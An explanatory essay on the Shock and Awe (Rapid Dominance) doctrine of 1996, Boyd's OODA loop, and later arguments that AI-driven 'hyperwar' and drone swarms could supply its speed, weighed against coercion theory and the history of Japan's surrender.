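# Shock and Awe, Rapid Dominance and the Speed of AI-Enabled War

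## What Ullman and Wade proposed in 1996

Rapid Dominance is a military doctrine for defeating an enemy by acting so quickly, and against so many points at once, that its will to resist collapses. Shock and Awe is the state of fear, confusion and helplessness that the doctrine aims to impose. The phrase has also been the doctrine's popular name since the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Ullman and Wade (1996) set out the doctrine in *Shock and Awe*, a study of how the United States might fight after the Cold War. Writers on military artificial intelligence have since argued that machines can supply the speed it requires. Their argument raises the older question of whether deciding and striking faster than an enemy can paralyse it and make it yield.

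### The study and its occasion

Harlan Ullman was a former Navy man who worked at two Washington research institutes. James Wade, a scientist and former infantry officer, had been the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. By 1996 he ran Defense Group Inc., the company that carried out the study for the US military's National Defense University. Four retired commanders worked with them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Charles Horner had led the allied air forces and Fred Franks had led an army corps. The other two were admirals, Bud Edney and Jonathan Howe.

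The group saw a military with no rival and a shrinking budget. Active strength had fallen from 2.2 million to about 1.5 million, and they expected voters to support less military spending without a Soviet threat. Commercial computing was getting better and cheaper every year, while military computer systems were often obsolete by the time they were delivered. The group also expected future enemies to avoid direct battle, as North Vietnam had.

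The existing doctrine, decisive force, meant massing enough strength to destroy the enemy's military capability. Most planners took the Gulf War as proof that it worked. Ullman and Wade looked at how long it had taken. The coalition needed nearly six months to bring over half a million troops to the region, then fought for 41 days, including a four-day land offensive. Ullman and Wade imagined the same war twenty years on and suggested that a Rapid Dominance force might finish it in days, or perhaps hours.

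### Definitions and the contrast with decisive force

Ullman and Wade define "rapid" as "the ability to move quickly before an adversary can react", from the first deployment to the settlement of the conflict. A slow force is therefore rapid if its enemy is slower. They define "dominance" as control over the enemy's will, both physically, by destroying, disarming or disrupting the enemy, and psychologically, by ending its wish to resist or persuading it to accept terms before any fighting starts. They compare the two doctrines roughly as follows.

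| | Rapid Dominance | Decisive force |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Control the enemy's will, perceptions and understanding | Prevail over the enemy's military capabilities |
| Force size | Possibly smaller than the enemy's, with better technology, training and technique | Large and materially overwhelming |
| Speed | Essential | Desirable |
| Casualties | Possibly few on both sides | Potentially higher on both sides |
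| Technique | Paralyse, shock, unnerve, deny, destroy | Systematic destruction, sometimes attrition |

The row on casualties seems inconsistent with the rest of the argument, because the shock Ullman and Wade have in mind is, in extreme cases, a non-nuclear equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They reconcile the two by supposing that an enemy who sees what could happen will give in before most of it does. Keeping casualties low therefore depends on the enemy's will breaking early. If it holds, Ullman and Wade fall back on decisive force, meaning conventional attack and the occupation of territory.

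A Rapid Dominance force needs four characteristics. The first is knowledge. Planners have to know where enemy units are and also understand the enemy's leaders, culture and values, so that they can tell what will frighten that particular opponent. Knowledge also includes monitoring enemy communications during the attack to measure how much shock the strikes are causing.

The second, rapidity, covers planning, deciding, deploying and striking. Ullman and Wade's targets were air and missile strikes and special forces within one to three days of a crisis, a joint force of up to corps size within five to ten days, and a second corps within ten to thirty. Much of the speed they wanted was therefore in moving forces by ship and transport aircraft.

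Brilliance, the third, means a very high standard of execution, with authority to act delegated down to the individual soldier. In their introduction, Ullman and Wade describe a level of competence that can "virtually institutionalize" brilliance, but in a later chapter they say this is impossible and settle for setting the standard.

The fourth is control of the environment, which combines physical control of land, sea, air and space with control over information. Its main tool is "signature management", the shaping of what enemy radar, cameras and listening posts pick up, so that a small unit looks large or a large one goes undetected. The other tools are jamming, deception and false reports.

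### From sensor to shock

The mechanism starts with a network of sensors on satellites, drones, aircraft and the ground, which locate and identify a target. Computers combine the sensors' reports, and the network carries the result in near real time to the best-placed "shooter", which may be a single rifleman or a naval battle group. Someone assigns the target and gives the order to fire, or has granted that authority in advance. After the strike, the sensors assess the damage, and the sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain, begins again.

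Ullman and Wade thought command was as likely as technology to slow this chain. They report that in a NATO computer war game, the simulated enemy advanced faster than the defenders could respond, because officers kept referring decisions to their superiors. They recommend something like the US Navy's "command by negation", a practice from the 1980s in which subordinates act on their own and the commander steps in only to stop or change what they are doing.

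When the chain runs fast enough, American forces act "inside the adversary's decision loop". The idea comes from *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of briefings that John Boyd, a fighter pilot and US Air Force colonel, gave from the 1970s onwards. Boyd argued that each side in a fight repeats a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. To win, a side should run through the cycle faster than its opponent or, better, get inside the opponent's cycle, by compressing its own time and stretching out the enemy's. The enemy then cannot form a mental picture that fits what is happening, so it overreacts to some moves and underreacts to others until its system falls into disorder. Boyd started from dogfights, where a plane that gains and loses energy more quickly can make a pursuer overshoot, and then applied the principle to the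 German defeat of France in 1940.

Speed is only part of this. Boyd nearly always wrote of operating "inside" an enemy's loop and defined the loop on paper only in his last briefing, according to *Influence strategies*, a web essay on his work from Slightly East of New. In the finished diagram, which Air University's *Errata* reproduces in full, orientation depends on culture, heritage and previous experience as well as new information. Orientation also guides action directly, so practised people can often skip the explicit decision. Decision-cycle compression, the shortening of one pass through the loop, helps a side whose orientation is sound but leads a side that has misread the enemy to make its mistake sooner.

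Ullman and Wade use Boyd's vocabulary without naming him, and two of their four characteristics match his advice. Rapidity shortens one's own decision cycle, and control of the environment lengthens the enemy's by corrupting what it observes. They add scale to his ideas. A unit hit before it can respond suffers a local shock. They argue that when this happens across the whole battlefield at once, the effect becomes strategic and reaches the enemy's leaders and population, with live television helping to spread it. They describe this simultaneity, or concurrency, as a central tenet of the doctrine.

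Ullman and Wade's argument depends mostly on this step from local to strategic shock, but their support for it is weak. Their main precedents are the near-simultaneous strikes of the American campaigns in Panama in 1989 and Kuwait in 1991. Yet they concede that American superiority in both was so great that winning largely required only drafting a coherent plan and executing it. Neither case can therefore show whether simultaneity or superior strength produced the victory.

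### Paralysis and the breaking of will

Ullman and Wade conflate two reasons an enemy might stop fighting. One is functional paralysis, where the enemy cannot respond because its command, communications or senses have failed or are overloaded. The other is a broken will, where the enemy could still resist but chooses to give in. The conflation is clearest where they write of acting fast enough to "paralyze its will to carry on".

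The distinction matters because the means to one can hinder the other. Ullman and Wade want to leave the enemy "blind, deaf, and dumb", but also want it to receive an unmistakable message that compliance is its only option. A government that has lost contact with its army may not know how badly the war is going, and it cannot order the army to stop. To surrender, leaders must understand their position, agree on a decision and pass it down. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, writes in his introduction that the enemy "must decide to end the conflict for you to win".

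Paralysis also wears off. In one passage Ullman and Wade come close to separating the two conditions when they write that further actions must follow if the aim goes beyond "only temporary paralysis". The attacker has to keep the enemy stunned long enough to affect its will. Otherwise the enemy absorbs the blows, gains confidence and changes tactics, as happened under the bombing of the Second World War and in the air war over North Vietnam. Horner adds in his appendix that an enemy with time to get used to attack becomes numb at best. Franks, an army officer, observes in his own appendix that Iraqi forces left Kuwait only after coalition troops attacked on the ground, despite the earlier air campaign.

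### The historical models

Ullman and Wade announce nine historical examples of Shock and Awe but describe ten, because they leave the stun-grenade model unnumbered. They list weaknesses for nearly all of them and are more candid than the doctrine's reputation would suggest.

Ullman and Wade use Hiroshima and Nagasaki as their example of sudden destruction on a scale that a society cannot comprehend. They argue that Japan was ready for suicidal resistance until the second bomb, and that its resolve broke because the Japanese could not grasp how a single aircraft could carry such power. The bombs worked on Japan's will to fight, since its leaders could still make decisions and communicate. Ullman and Wade doubt that non-nuclear weapons can match the scale and speed of these attacks, that an attacker could achieve the same effect without unacceptable harm to society, and that any president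 would give the order.

The Blitzkrieg model works mainly by paralyzing the enemy. In 1940, German forces probed the enemy line, broke through on a narrow front and spread out in the rear, and defenders who found their front broken panicked or surrendered. The method uses little force relative to its effect, but it requires either a brilliant attacker or an almost totally incompetent defender, and a country has to keep paying for the training and equipment that sustain its edge. It is of little use against guerrillas because, as Ullman and Wade note of Vietnam, there are few lines to penetrate.

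Their "Sun Tzu" model, named after the ancient Chinese strategist, rests on selective, ruthless killing. In the story they retell, the King of Wu challenged Sun Tzu to drill the royal concubines, who laughed at his orders. He beheaded the chief concubine, then a second, and the rest marched perfectly. They describe the method as "instant decapitation of military or societal targets". Decapitation now means killing or capturing leaders to stop an enemy from fighting, whereas the concubines obeyed because they had seen others killed and could still follow commands. They admit that the United States might never authorise "quasi- or real assassination", and that the method needs intelligence from human sources, which they call "not an American strong point".

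Ullman and Wade name their stun-grenade model, the clearest example of paralysis, after Britain's Special Air Service. A hostage-rescue team throws in a grenade whose light and noise leave everyone in the room briefly helpless. On a larger scale, an attacker would cut an enemy's communications, blind its sensors and feed it false signals. They concede that the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion may be the only technology that could do this over a wide area, and that the attacker must know exactly whom and what to stun.

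The other six get shorter treatment here:

- Overwhelming Force is the existing American doctrine, expensive and slow to move.
- Massive Bombardment wears an enemy down over time. They admit that it did not achieve this in Europe in the Second World War, and doubt that politics would allow it again.
- The Haitian model is a bluff: Haitian leaders reportedly marched the same few battalions past French visitors again and again until the force seemed huge. It requires knowing how the audience will react, and a show of force may provoke an opponent instead.
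- The Roman Legions relied on a reputation for certain revenge, which the United States could not claim after the seizure of its Tehran embassy in 1979.
- Decay and Default, the slow pressure of embargoes and harassment, usually takes too long.
- The Royal Canadian Mounted Police model means striking from a distance instead of sending troops, and it is the only one for which they list no weakness of its own.

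Several of these models depend little or not at all on speed. Bombardment and embargo build up their effects over time, and Roman vengeance could take a long time to arrive. Ullman and Wade acknowledge this, so their history is a better guide to the many ways of frightening people than to the value of doing it quickly.

### What they expected of machines

The doctrine needed more information than people could absorb. Ullman and Wade therefore wanted software to filter and merge data from many sensors, and automatic target recognition to pick out targets in images. For planning, they list "machine intelligence", plans that update themselves as new information arrives, and partly automated decision aids for commanders. They give these only as headings and don't explain how they would work. The obstacles in 1996 were more basic. An army radio then in use carried less than 10 kilobits per second,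 which they call "woefully inadequate".

Ullman and Wade were cautious about robots. They thought robots could concentrate sensors and weapons faster, keep a battle going around the clock with fewer people, enter places too dangerous for troops, and perhaps frighten the enemy by their presence. But the field had so far disappointed, which they blamed mostly on planners treating robots as replacements for manned systems rather than as machines for narrow tasks. They never proposed handing command to a machine, and wrote that decisions would still rest on judgement and on confidence in the intelligence.

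Ullman and Wade hoped all this would greatly reduce the number of troops needed. As few as 2,000 might hold off an enemy of 10,000 to 20,000, and a full corps might deploy within five to ten days. The figure of 2,000 is a goal with no calculation or war game behind it, and they list feasibility studies and wargaming as work still to do.

### The caveats

Ullman and Wade say that Rapid Dominance is not a "silver bullet" and cannot make up for a major policy blunder. They cite Vietnam and Somalia as wars in which military means did not fit the political aim. They expect the doctrine to work best against a conventional state that values its armed forces and depends on technology, and less well against poorer countries. They also expect it to reduce, but not eliminate, the fog of war, the uncertainty commanders face.

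Two of their cases bear more directly on the central idea. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was fast, surprising and destructive, but it drove the United States to fight. The other case, from Edney's appendix, took place during an Israeli operation in southern Lebanon in 1996. Israeli forces answered a single rocket, fired from close to a United Nations camp, with an artillery barrage that killed more than 100 refugees. Israel had control of the air, drones overhead and accurate guns, so the chain from detection to fire worked. Edney judged the result a public relations disaster and a failure of the mission, and concluded that a rapid response "may not always be the right tactic".

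## The case that AI supplies the speed the doctrine lacked

In 1996, people still had to choose targets and approve strikes, which limited how fast Rapid Dominance could work. In 2017, John Allen and Amir Husain argued in "On Hyperwar", published by the U.S. Naval Institute, that machines could take over nearly all of those decisions. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, sat on the board of SparkCognition, the AI company Husain had founded, so both had a commercial interest in the argument. Most of what follows builds on their article.

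### Hyperwar

Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that one pass through the loop takes almost no time. People would still set broad goals, but machines would plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further instructions.

The argument starts from the limits on how many decisions people can make, and how fast, before they need rest. Tired people fall back on instinct. Allen and Husain cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decided appeals wrongly when they were short of glucose. The point holds without that example, because a headquarters has a fixed number of officers, who need sleep.

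Once engineers have a program that makes a certain kind of decision well, an army can copy it onto as many computers as it can buy. Allen and Husain call the result an essentially "infinite supply" of decision-making. The supply would be finite, since computers need power and data links, but it would far exceed what any staff could provide.

Skill would spread in the same way. Engineers can copy an AI pilot's whole set of behaviours from one aircraft to another, which is impossible with a veteran pilot's years of experience. A drone could switch from attacking air defences to fighting other aircraft by loading a different neural network. If the enemy shot it down, its operators would lose only the hardware.

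Allen and Husain base their case for concurrency on the old principle that battles depend on who is stronger at a particular place and time. A small force can beat a large one if it arrives all together where the enemy cannot reinforce quickly enough. This requires working out where the enemy can send help, assigning targets, moving every unit and directing its fire, which a human staff does slowly. Machines could coordinate many sensors and weapons almost instantly to strike, disperse and strike again. Allen and Husain write that much larger forces "often will be dislocated psychologically".

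That phrase is the article's closest link to Shock and Awe, but Allen and Husain do not develop it and never mention Ullman and Wade. The only work they credit is *Ghost Fleet*, Peter Singer and August Cole's novel about a future war. The resemblance probably comes from Boyd, whose loop both the article and Shock and Awe use.

### Two destroyers

Allen and Husain illustrate the difference they expect AI to make with two fictional attacks on an American destroyer. In one, the ship has no AI to defend it. An unnoticed cyber attack corrupts its sensors and locks the crew out of its defensive weapons. A swarm of autonomous weapons then strikes in waves, with some setting up attacks for others. The sailors have only seconds to react, and they cannot. Within minutes, the wounded captain gives the order to abandon ship.

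The other ship, the USS *Infinity*, comes under attack on 28 May 2027. Its AI defeats the cyber intrusion within microseconds, infers in under a second that a larger attack will follow, and warns the rest of the fleet. It calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain already has authority to fire and releases a swarm of defensive drones with a sweep of the hand. Some attackers still get through, destroy antennas and a gun, hit the ship at the waterline and kill several of the crew. Software reroutes power and helps put out the fires, and the ship survives. The captain concludes that the crew nearly lost the ship at almost every point where a human had to act.

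The stories are illustrations and are not evidence that such systems would work. They do make clear that Allen and Husain have functional paralysis in mind, since nobody's will breaks in either story. The undefended crew stops fighting because its ship is blind, disarmed and sinking. The *Infinity*'s captain is "shaken but not frightened" after losing sailors to an attack that lasted minutes.

### What AI would add to each characteristic

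Allen and Husain were not trying to revive Rapid Dominance, but their claims can be matched to the four characteristics Ullman and Wade required of it.

The argument about knowledge is that software can absorb more information than people can. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, imagines one AI system interpreting the output of millions of sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea. As evidence that machines perceive well, he cites an AI that beat Stanford radiologists at reading chest X-rays. Such perception would help a commander find tanks, but Ullman and Wade also wanted planners to know what a particular enemy values and fears. On that, Husain offers only the expectation that software will predict the enemy's likely counter-moves. The omission is serious. The National Interest's *Slogan or Strategy?*, a reassessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, credits the campaign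 with rapidity and brilliance but judges its knowledge of the enemy deficient.

AI also changes what commanders see. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that officers will increasingly judge options that an algorithm has already filtered and ranked. If an enemy corrupts the algorithm's data, commanders will be misinformed before they begin to weigh those options.

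Rapidity is the part of the doctrine that AI most obviously matches. The Department of the Air Force (2026) describes threats as "too fast, too numerous, and too complex" for people to manage alone. It plans to use AI at every step of the OODA loop and to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. Ullman and Wade's rapidity also included moving an army corps overseas within days, and faster decisions do little to make ships move faster. Allen and Husain offer a partial answer: robots need mainly energy and ammunition, which would leave less to transport.

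AI best fits the doctrine's requirement for brilliance. Ullman and Wade concluded that nobody could institutionalise brilliance, but copying a trained model comes close to doing so, because every drone can then fly as well as the best one. The copies also share the model's weaknesses, so an enemy who learns to fool one drone may be able to fool them all.

Brilliance also depended on delegated authority. Command by negation now has a counterpart in the human "on the loop", who supervises a machine and can intervene, whereas a human "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that commanders should switch between the two as the situation changes, approving decisions that risk escalation and supervising machines where tempo matters more.

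Ullman and Wade imagined controlling the environment with large numbers of stealthy drones, mobile robots and decoys that would produce an "electronic Shock and Awe." AI would let such a swarm coordinate itself and react to the enemy's response. The cyber attack on the undefended destroyer was also a way to control the environment, since it hid the swarm from the crew before the first explosion. Annett also expects faster AI to steer an opponent's choices along predictable paths. This is close to Ullman and Wade's aim of controlling an enemy's perception and understanding, but Annett gives no example of it happening.

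### What a faster cycle gains

Suppose a strike takes six hours from the first sighting of a target to the explosion, with five hours for analysis and approval and one hour for the flight. If AI compresses the five hours to one minute, the decision is 300 times faster, but the whole cycle still takes 61 minutes, so it is only about six times faster.

More generally, if deciding takes time *d* and flying takes time *f*, making the decision *s* times faster speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of (*d* + *f*) / (*d*/*s* + *f*). However much software speeds up the decision, the gain cannot exceed (*d* + *f*) / *f*, which is six in this example. A shorter flight raises that limit. If a drone is already circling five minutes from the target, the same change cuts the cycle from 305 minutes to six, making it about 51 times faster. Hyperwar therefore suits cyber attacks, which have no flight time,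 and weapons that are already close to their targets.

Concurrency has a different effect. Suppose there are sixty targets and enough aircraft for all of them, and each aircraft leaves as soon as its target is approved.

| | First strike lands | Last strike lands | Warning for the last target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one target at a time | 6 hours | 301 hours | 295 hours |
| AI, one target at a time | 61 minutes | 120 minutes | 59 minutes |
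| Sixty copies of the AI, all targets at once | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | None |

Using sixty copies of the AI instead of one removes the 59 minutes in which the enemy could have learned from the first explosion and moved, hidden or fired back. Ullman and Wade wanted this effect from simultaneous blows. The extra copies do not shorten the cycle for any single target, and they finish the campaign less than twice as fast.

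A human staff could also organise a simultaneous strike by spending 300 hours on the plan and holding every aircraft back until it was finished. Planners in Panama and Kuwait did something similar for their opening strikes. This works against buildings, but a mobile missile launcher will have moved by then. AI's advantage is therefore greatest against moving targets and after the opening strike, when it could organise another simultaneous strike within minutes.

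Husain describes how software might choose where to strike. Planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces. He would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time and compare the forces in each one. Suppose a defender has 100 equal units spread evenly over ten cells, and an attacker has 40. The attacker is outnumbered five to two overall, but by sending everything into one cell it gains a four-to-one advantage until reinforcements arrive. No human could track thousands of these changing ratios, while an AI could practise against itself millions of times. The program he describes is meant to achieve "maximum attrition" at the least cost. It would be a very efficient form of decisive force, but it would not measure whether the enemy is closer to giving in.

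Concurrency also needs many weapons, and Husain argues that drones are cheap enough to supply them. He puts an American attack helicopter at $100 million to $125 million and a Turkish TB2 drone at about $2 million. One helicopter carries 8 to 16 anti-tank missiles, while the same money would buy at least fifty drones that together carry a hundred. Other countries can make the same calculation, and much of Husain's article lists those already building such drones.

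### From hyperwar to official policy

By 2021 the claims had become stronger. Husain wrote that a small force of drones under AI control could "always" outmanoeuvre and outmass a much larger conventional force at critical points. His main evidence about combat was a 2020 dogfighting contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which AI won easily against human F-16 pilots. He acknowledges that people have questioned whether the rules were fair. A dogfight is also a contest of reflexes, so winning one does not show that AI can run a campaign.

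In *AI Will Change War*, the summary of a talk they gave to a Pentagon programme, Allen and Husain (2021) link tempo directly to will, arguing that moving quickly through the OODA loop will force an opponent's own loop to zero, "leading to a moral collapse". Presumably they mean that the opponent will have no time to complete a cycle. That would be functional paralysis rather than a broken will, and the summary gives no example of an enemy that gave in.

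The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now known, has made speed official policy. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed its AI strategy, a six-page memo, on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he calls for the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", a term that usually refers to AI systems failing to do what people intend.

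The memo sets up seven projects, three of them for combat:

- Agent Network will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Swarm Forge will pair elite combat units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Ender's Foundry will build faster simulations.

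Much of the speed Hegseth wants is administrative. He wants troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive internal rules that get in the way. He also wants developers to release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is Boyd's idea applied to software. Hegseth does not mention Rapid Dominance or breaking an enemy's will. The closest he comes is Project Grant, an intelligence project meant to turn deterrence from a fixed posture into "dynamic pressure", and the memo describes it in a single sentence. The Biden administration had already pressed for rapid adoption of commercial AI in its 2023 strategy, though with less specific plans (Defense One, 2026).

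In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) similarly expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with combat. But CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of Chinese articles, found that most writers expect humans to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical fighting. One of their reasons is that war is ultimately about influencing a human enemy.

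China is nonetheless buying the technology. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of war, including systems to support commanders' decisions. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, the military newspaper PLA Daily called for faster adoption of AI, according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.

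### Taking humans out of the loop

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the strongest version of this argument in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He writes that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, "will lose" once AI can match people at every cognitive task. He thinks systems built specifically for war may reach that level sooner.

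Lacey pictures thousands of swarms, each made up of thousands of drones. The first drones to arrive are meant to be shot down while transmitting data on what hit them, which the next wave uses. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 against the first target, software travelling with the swarm reassigns the rest. Programs higher up can move forces in from another region. The whole system rewrites itself during the fighting based on its results, and may be ten times better by the end of the first day. A side that pauses for a human decision gives its enemy time to adapt and strike again. People would still decide whether to start the war. Their last order would be the "commander's intent", a set of instructions perhaps tens of thousands of pages long.

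The argument holds best where weapons are already in contact and act within seconds. On the *Infinity*, waiting a minute for human approval could mean losing the ship. In the hypothetical strike with the hour-long flight, an extra minute adds less than 2 per cent to the cycle, and a commander could keep reviewing the decision while the aircraft was in the air. Lacey's rule is therefore too broad, even if he is right about the opening minutes of a war between swarms.

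Lacey also concedes that war between AI systems would be mathematical attrition, because machines do not suddenly lose their will or confidence. The losing side "may refuse to accept defeat", or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. In either case, soldiers would have to fight on the ground. Ullman and Wade expected shock to spread from stunned units to the leaders and population behind them. Drones cannot panic, so the shock would have to reach those people some other way.

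## The case that faster war does not make an enemy yield

Since the First World War, air forces have tried to frighten an enemy's leaders and civilians into giving up while its army can still fight. In 1996 Ullman hoped that Rapid Dominance could do this without nuclear weapons, but he no longer seems to believe it. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, he wrote in The Hill that strategic bombing with conventional weapons "has never worked" (*Strategic bombing worked only once*, 2026). He lists Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as failures, and adds that German industry produced more planes, ships and equipment in the autumn of 1944, at the height of the Allied bombing, than at any other time in the war.

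His one exception is Japan in 1945. He argues that its leaders could tolerate huge air raids but found "one plane, one bomb, one city gone" inconceivable. He calls this "pure shock and awe" and says only nuclear weapons could produce it. In 1996, when he and Wade still hoped for a non-nuclear equivalent, they explained Japan's surrender the same way. He doesn't mention that hope, or AI, in either column.

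The second column makes a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. In *How might Trump and Netanyahu end the Iran war?*, Ullman (2026) writes that conventional bombing has never "on its own, forced unconditional surrender". In 1999 Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing, though the threat of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support probably contributed. Serbia did not surrender unconditionally, since its president stayed in power, but NATO got most of what it wanted. Bombing can therefore help to win a concession, and its success depends heavily on how much the attacker demands.

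### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Robert Pape explained why in *Bombing to Win*, also published in 1996. He treats a government's decision to resist as a calculation:

*R* = *B* × *p(B)* − *C* × *p(C)*

Here *B* is what the government gains if resistance succeeds, and *p(B)* is its estimate of the chance of success. *C* is what it could lose by fighting on, and *p(C)* is the chance of that loss. The government gives in when *R*, the value of resisting, falls below zero. Punishment means raising *C*, usually by hurting civilians. Denial means lowering *p(B)* by wrecking the government's military strategy.

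Suppose a government values a province at 100 and thinks that resisting gives it a 60 per cent chance of keeping the province and a 50 per cent chance of losses worth 40. Resisting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40. If the attacker doubles the losses, resisting is still worth 20. If the attacker instead cuts the chance of keeping the province to 10 per cent, the value drops to −10 and the government should concede.

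Pape concluded from twentieth-century air campaigns that denial sometimes works but punishment with conventional weapons hardly ever does. Governments will accept heavy civilian losses for aims they consider vital, and people under bombardment are usually too busy surviving to overthrow their government.

Speed is not in the formula, so it can affect the outcome only by changing one of the terms. Believers in AI can argue that it would, and this is their best reply to Ullman. The campaigns he lists lasted months or years, which gave the defenders time to adapt, and the 1996 study itself treated slow bombardment as a separate model from Rapid Dominance. An AI-run campaign might destroy an army's ability to fight before the army could disperse or make repairs, and *p(B)* would collapse within days.

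That argument seems right, but it only supports denial. An enemy that concedes because its army can no longer win has yielded to decisive force, delivered faster. Shock and Awe was supposed to go further and break the will of an enemy that could still resist.

Denial is also less likely to work when the attacker demands everything. President Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender and a say in choosing its next leader, so Iran's rulers stood to lose power if they conceded. If *B* in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 100, far more than the expected losses of 20. The government therefore keeps fighting, no matter how quickly the attacker has destroyed its army.

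### What made Japan surrender

Ullman's exception holds only if the atomic bombs caused Japan's surrender, which historians dispute. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Late on 8 August the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and within hours its troops invaded Manchuria. Japan's six-member war council met on the morning of 9 August and learned of the Nagasaki bomb during the meeting. The members agreed that the war had to end but split three to three over the terms. Emperor Hirohito broke the tie that night and had to intervene again on 14 August.

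Pape sees Japan's surrender as a case of denial. Japan's generals planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms, and the naval blockade and the Soviet attack convinced them that the plan would fail. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa also gives the Soviet attack more weight than the atomic bomb, because Tokyo had been hoping that Moscow would mediate. Sadao Asada, another historian, thinks the bomb was the greater shock and that it let the army save face by blaming its defeat on enemy science. Hirohito's statements support both views. His broadcast to the public mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb", while his message to the armed forces two days later cited the Soviet entry into the war and left out the bomb.

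The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came three days apart, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects on Japan's decision to surrender. The dispute still matters for Rapid Dominance, because Japan offers a rough test of whether suddenness makes an enemy yield. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, compared with the 70,000 whom Ullman counts at Hiroshima, and Japan fought on for five months. If the atomic bomb was decisive, the manner of the destruction mattered more than the number of dead, which favours Ullman and Wade's theory. But if Japan surrendered because of the Soviet attack, their best example of Shock and Awe does not support the theory.

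Even if *Shock and Awe* is right about the factors that broke Japan's resolve, an AI-directed raid would lack some of them. Thousands of drones could strike a country at once, but its leaders would know what a drone is and roughly how many more the attacker could build.

Japan's surrender also involved delays that American computers could not have shortened. Army leaders in Tokyo doubted that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic until the physicist Yoshio Nishina inspected the ruins on 8 August, and the final decision to surrender came six days later. Faster targeting shortens the attacker's decision cycle, but the enemy decides when to surrender, and a frightened, divided government may decide slowly.

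### Reading the enemy

An attacker who wants an enemy to yield sooner has to know what would make it yield. In Boyd's loop, working this out is part of orientation, the step of interpreting observations. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI can help commanders collect data and complete strikes faster, but that they cannot rely on it to understand the strategic situation.

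Johnson's main reason is that machine learning generalises from past examples, and war provides few good ones. Nobody has data on a nuclear crisis that ended in nuclear war, so a model would have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' guesses about how the enemy thinks. Opponents in war also react, and unlike opponents in a computer game, they can break or change the rules. People deal with new situations by guessing at the best explanation and revising it, and Johnson doubts that machines can do the same. He would leave people to judge when a state should sue for peace and when restraint would achieve more than force.

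Johnson also thinks that haste weakens the human check on machines. He cites studies in which people deferred more readily to a machine's judgement as their work became more stressful and they had less time. He quotes Boyd's warning that the fast rhythm of an army's lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the army loses its cohesion. A headquarters might carry out a thousand strikes while its government holds one meeting about what the war is for, and if the meeting changes the aim, those strikes will have served the old one.

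Johnson was writing before large language models came into wide use, and his view that algorithms work only in static, well-defined settings is now out of date. According to Scharre (2026), the American military used AI in Iran to rank targets and assemble strike packages while planners were redirecting aircraft in mid-flight.

Defenders of AI can also point out that human experts are poor judges of an enemy's will. For years, American officials misjudged North Vietnam's willingness to suffer, despite having the intuition and experience that Johnson values. A language model could read everything an enemy leader has said in public, in the original language, and might well do better.

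The lack of feedback is harder to overcome. An AI pilot can practise millions of simulated dogfights because engineers know the physics and can score the result. No one can check a simulation of a particular cabinet in the same way. There have been only a few dozen air campaigns meant to coerce a government, each against different leaders with different things at stake. Human analysts face the same problem and may do no better than a machine, so a planner has little basis for trusting either one's forecast of when an enemy will yield.

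The attack itself can make the forecast less accurate. Ullman and Wade wanted to measure shock by listening to enemy communications, but they also wanted to jam and destroy those communications, and the more of them the attacker jams or destroys, the less it can hear.

### Who is left to surrender

Functional paralysis can prolong a war, because leaders cut off from their army may not know that their chances have fallen. In Pape's formula, *p(B)* is the enemy leaders' own estimate of their chances. In the example above, a government whose real chance has dropped to 10 per cent will go on fighting if its last reliable report put the chance at 60 per cent.

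Leaders who want to stop fighting still need people to obey them. Paul Kecskemeti, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Strategic Surrender* (1958) that a victor accepts a surrender to avoid the last round of fighting against forces that could still do damage. Only an authority those forces recognise can get them to stop.

Japan's surrender nearly failed on the night of 14 August, when officers who wanted to continue the war occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of Hirohito's surrender broadcast. Senior commanders refused to join them, and the revolt collapsed by morning. The emperor then sent princes of his family to army headquarters overseas to make sure commanders there complied. If an American raid had killed Hirohito at the start of August, it would have counted as a successful decapitation, but it would also have removed the one man who could break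 the tie in the council and whom the army would obey.

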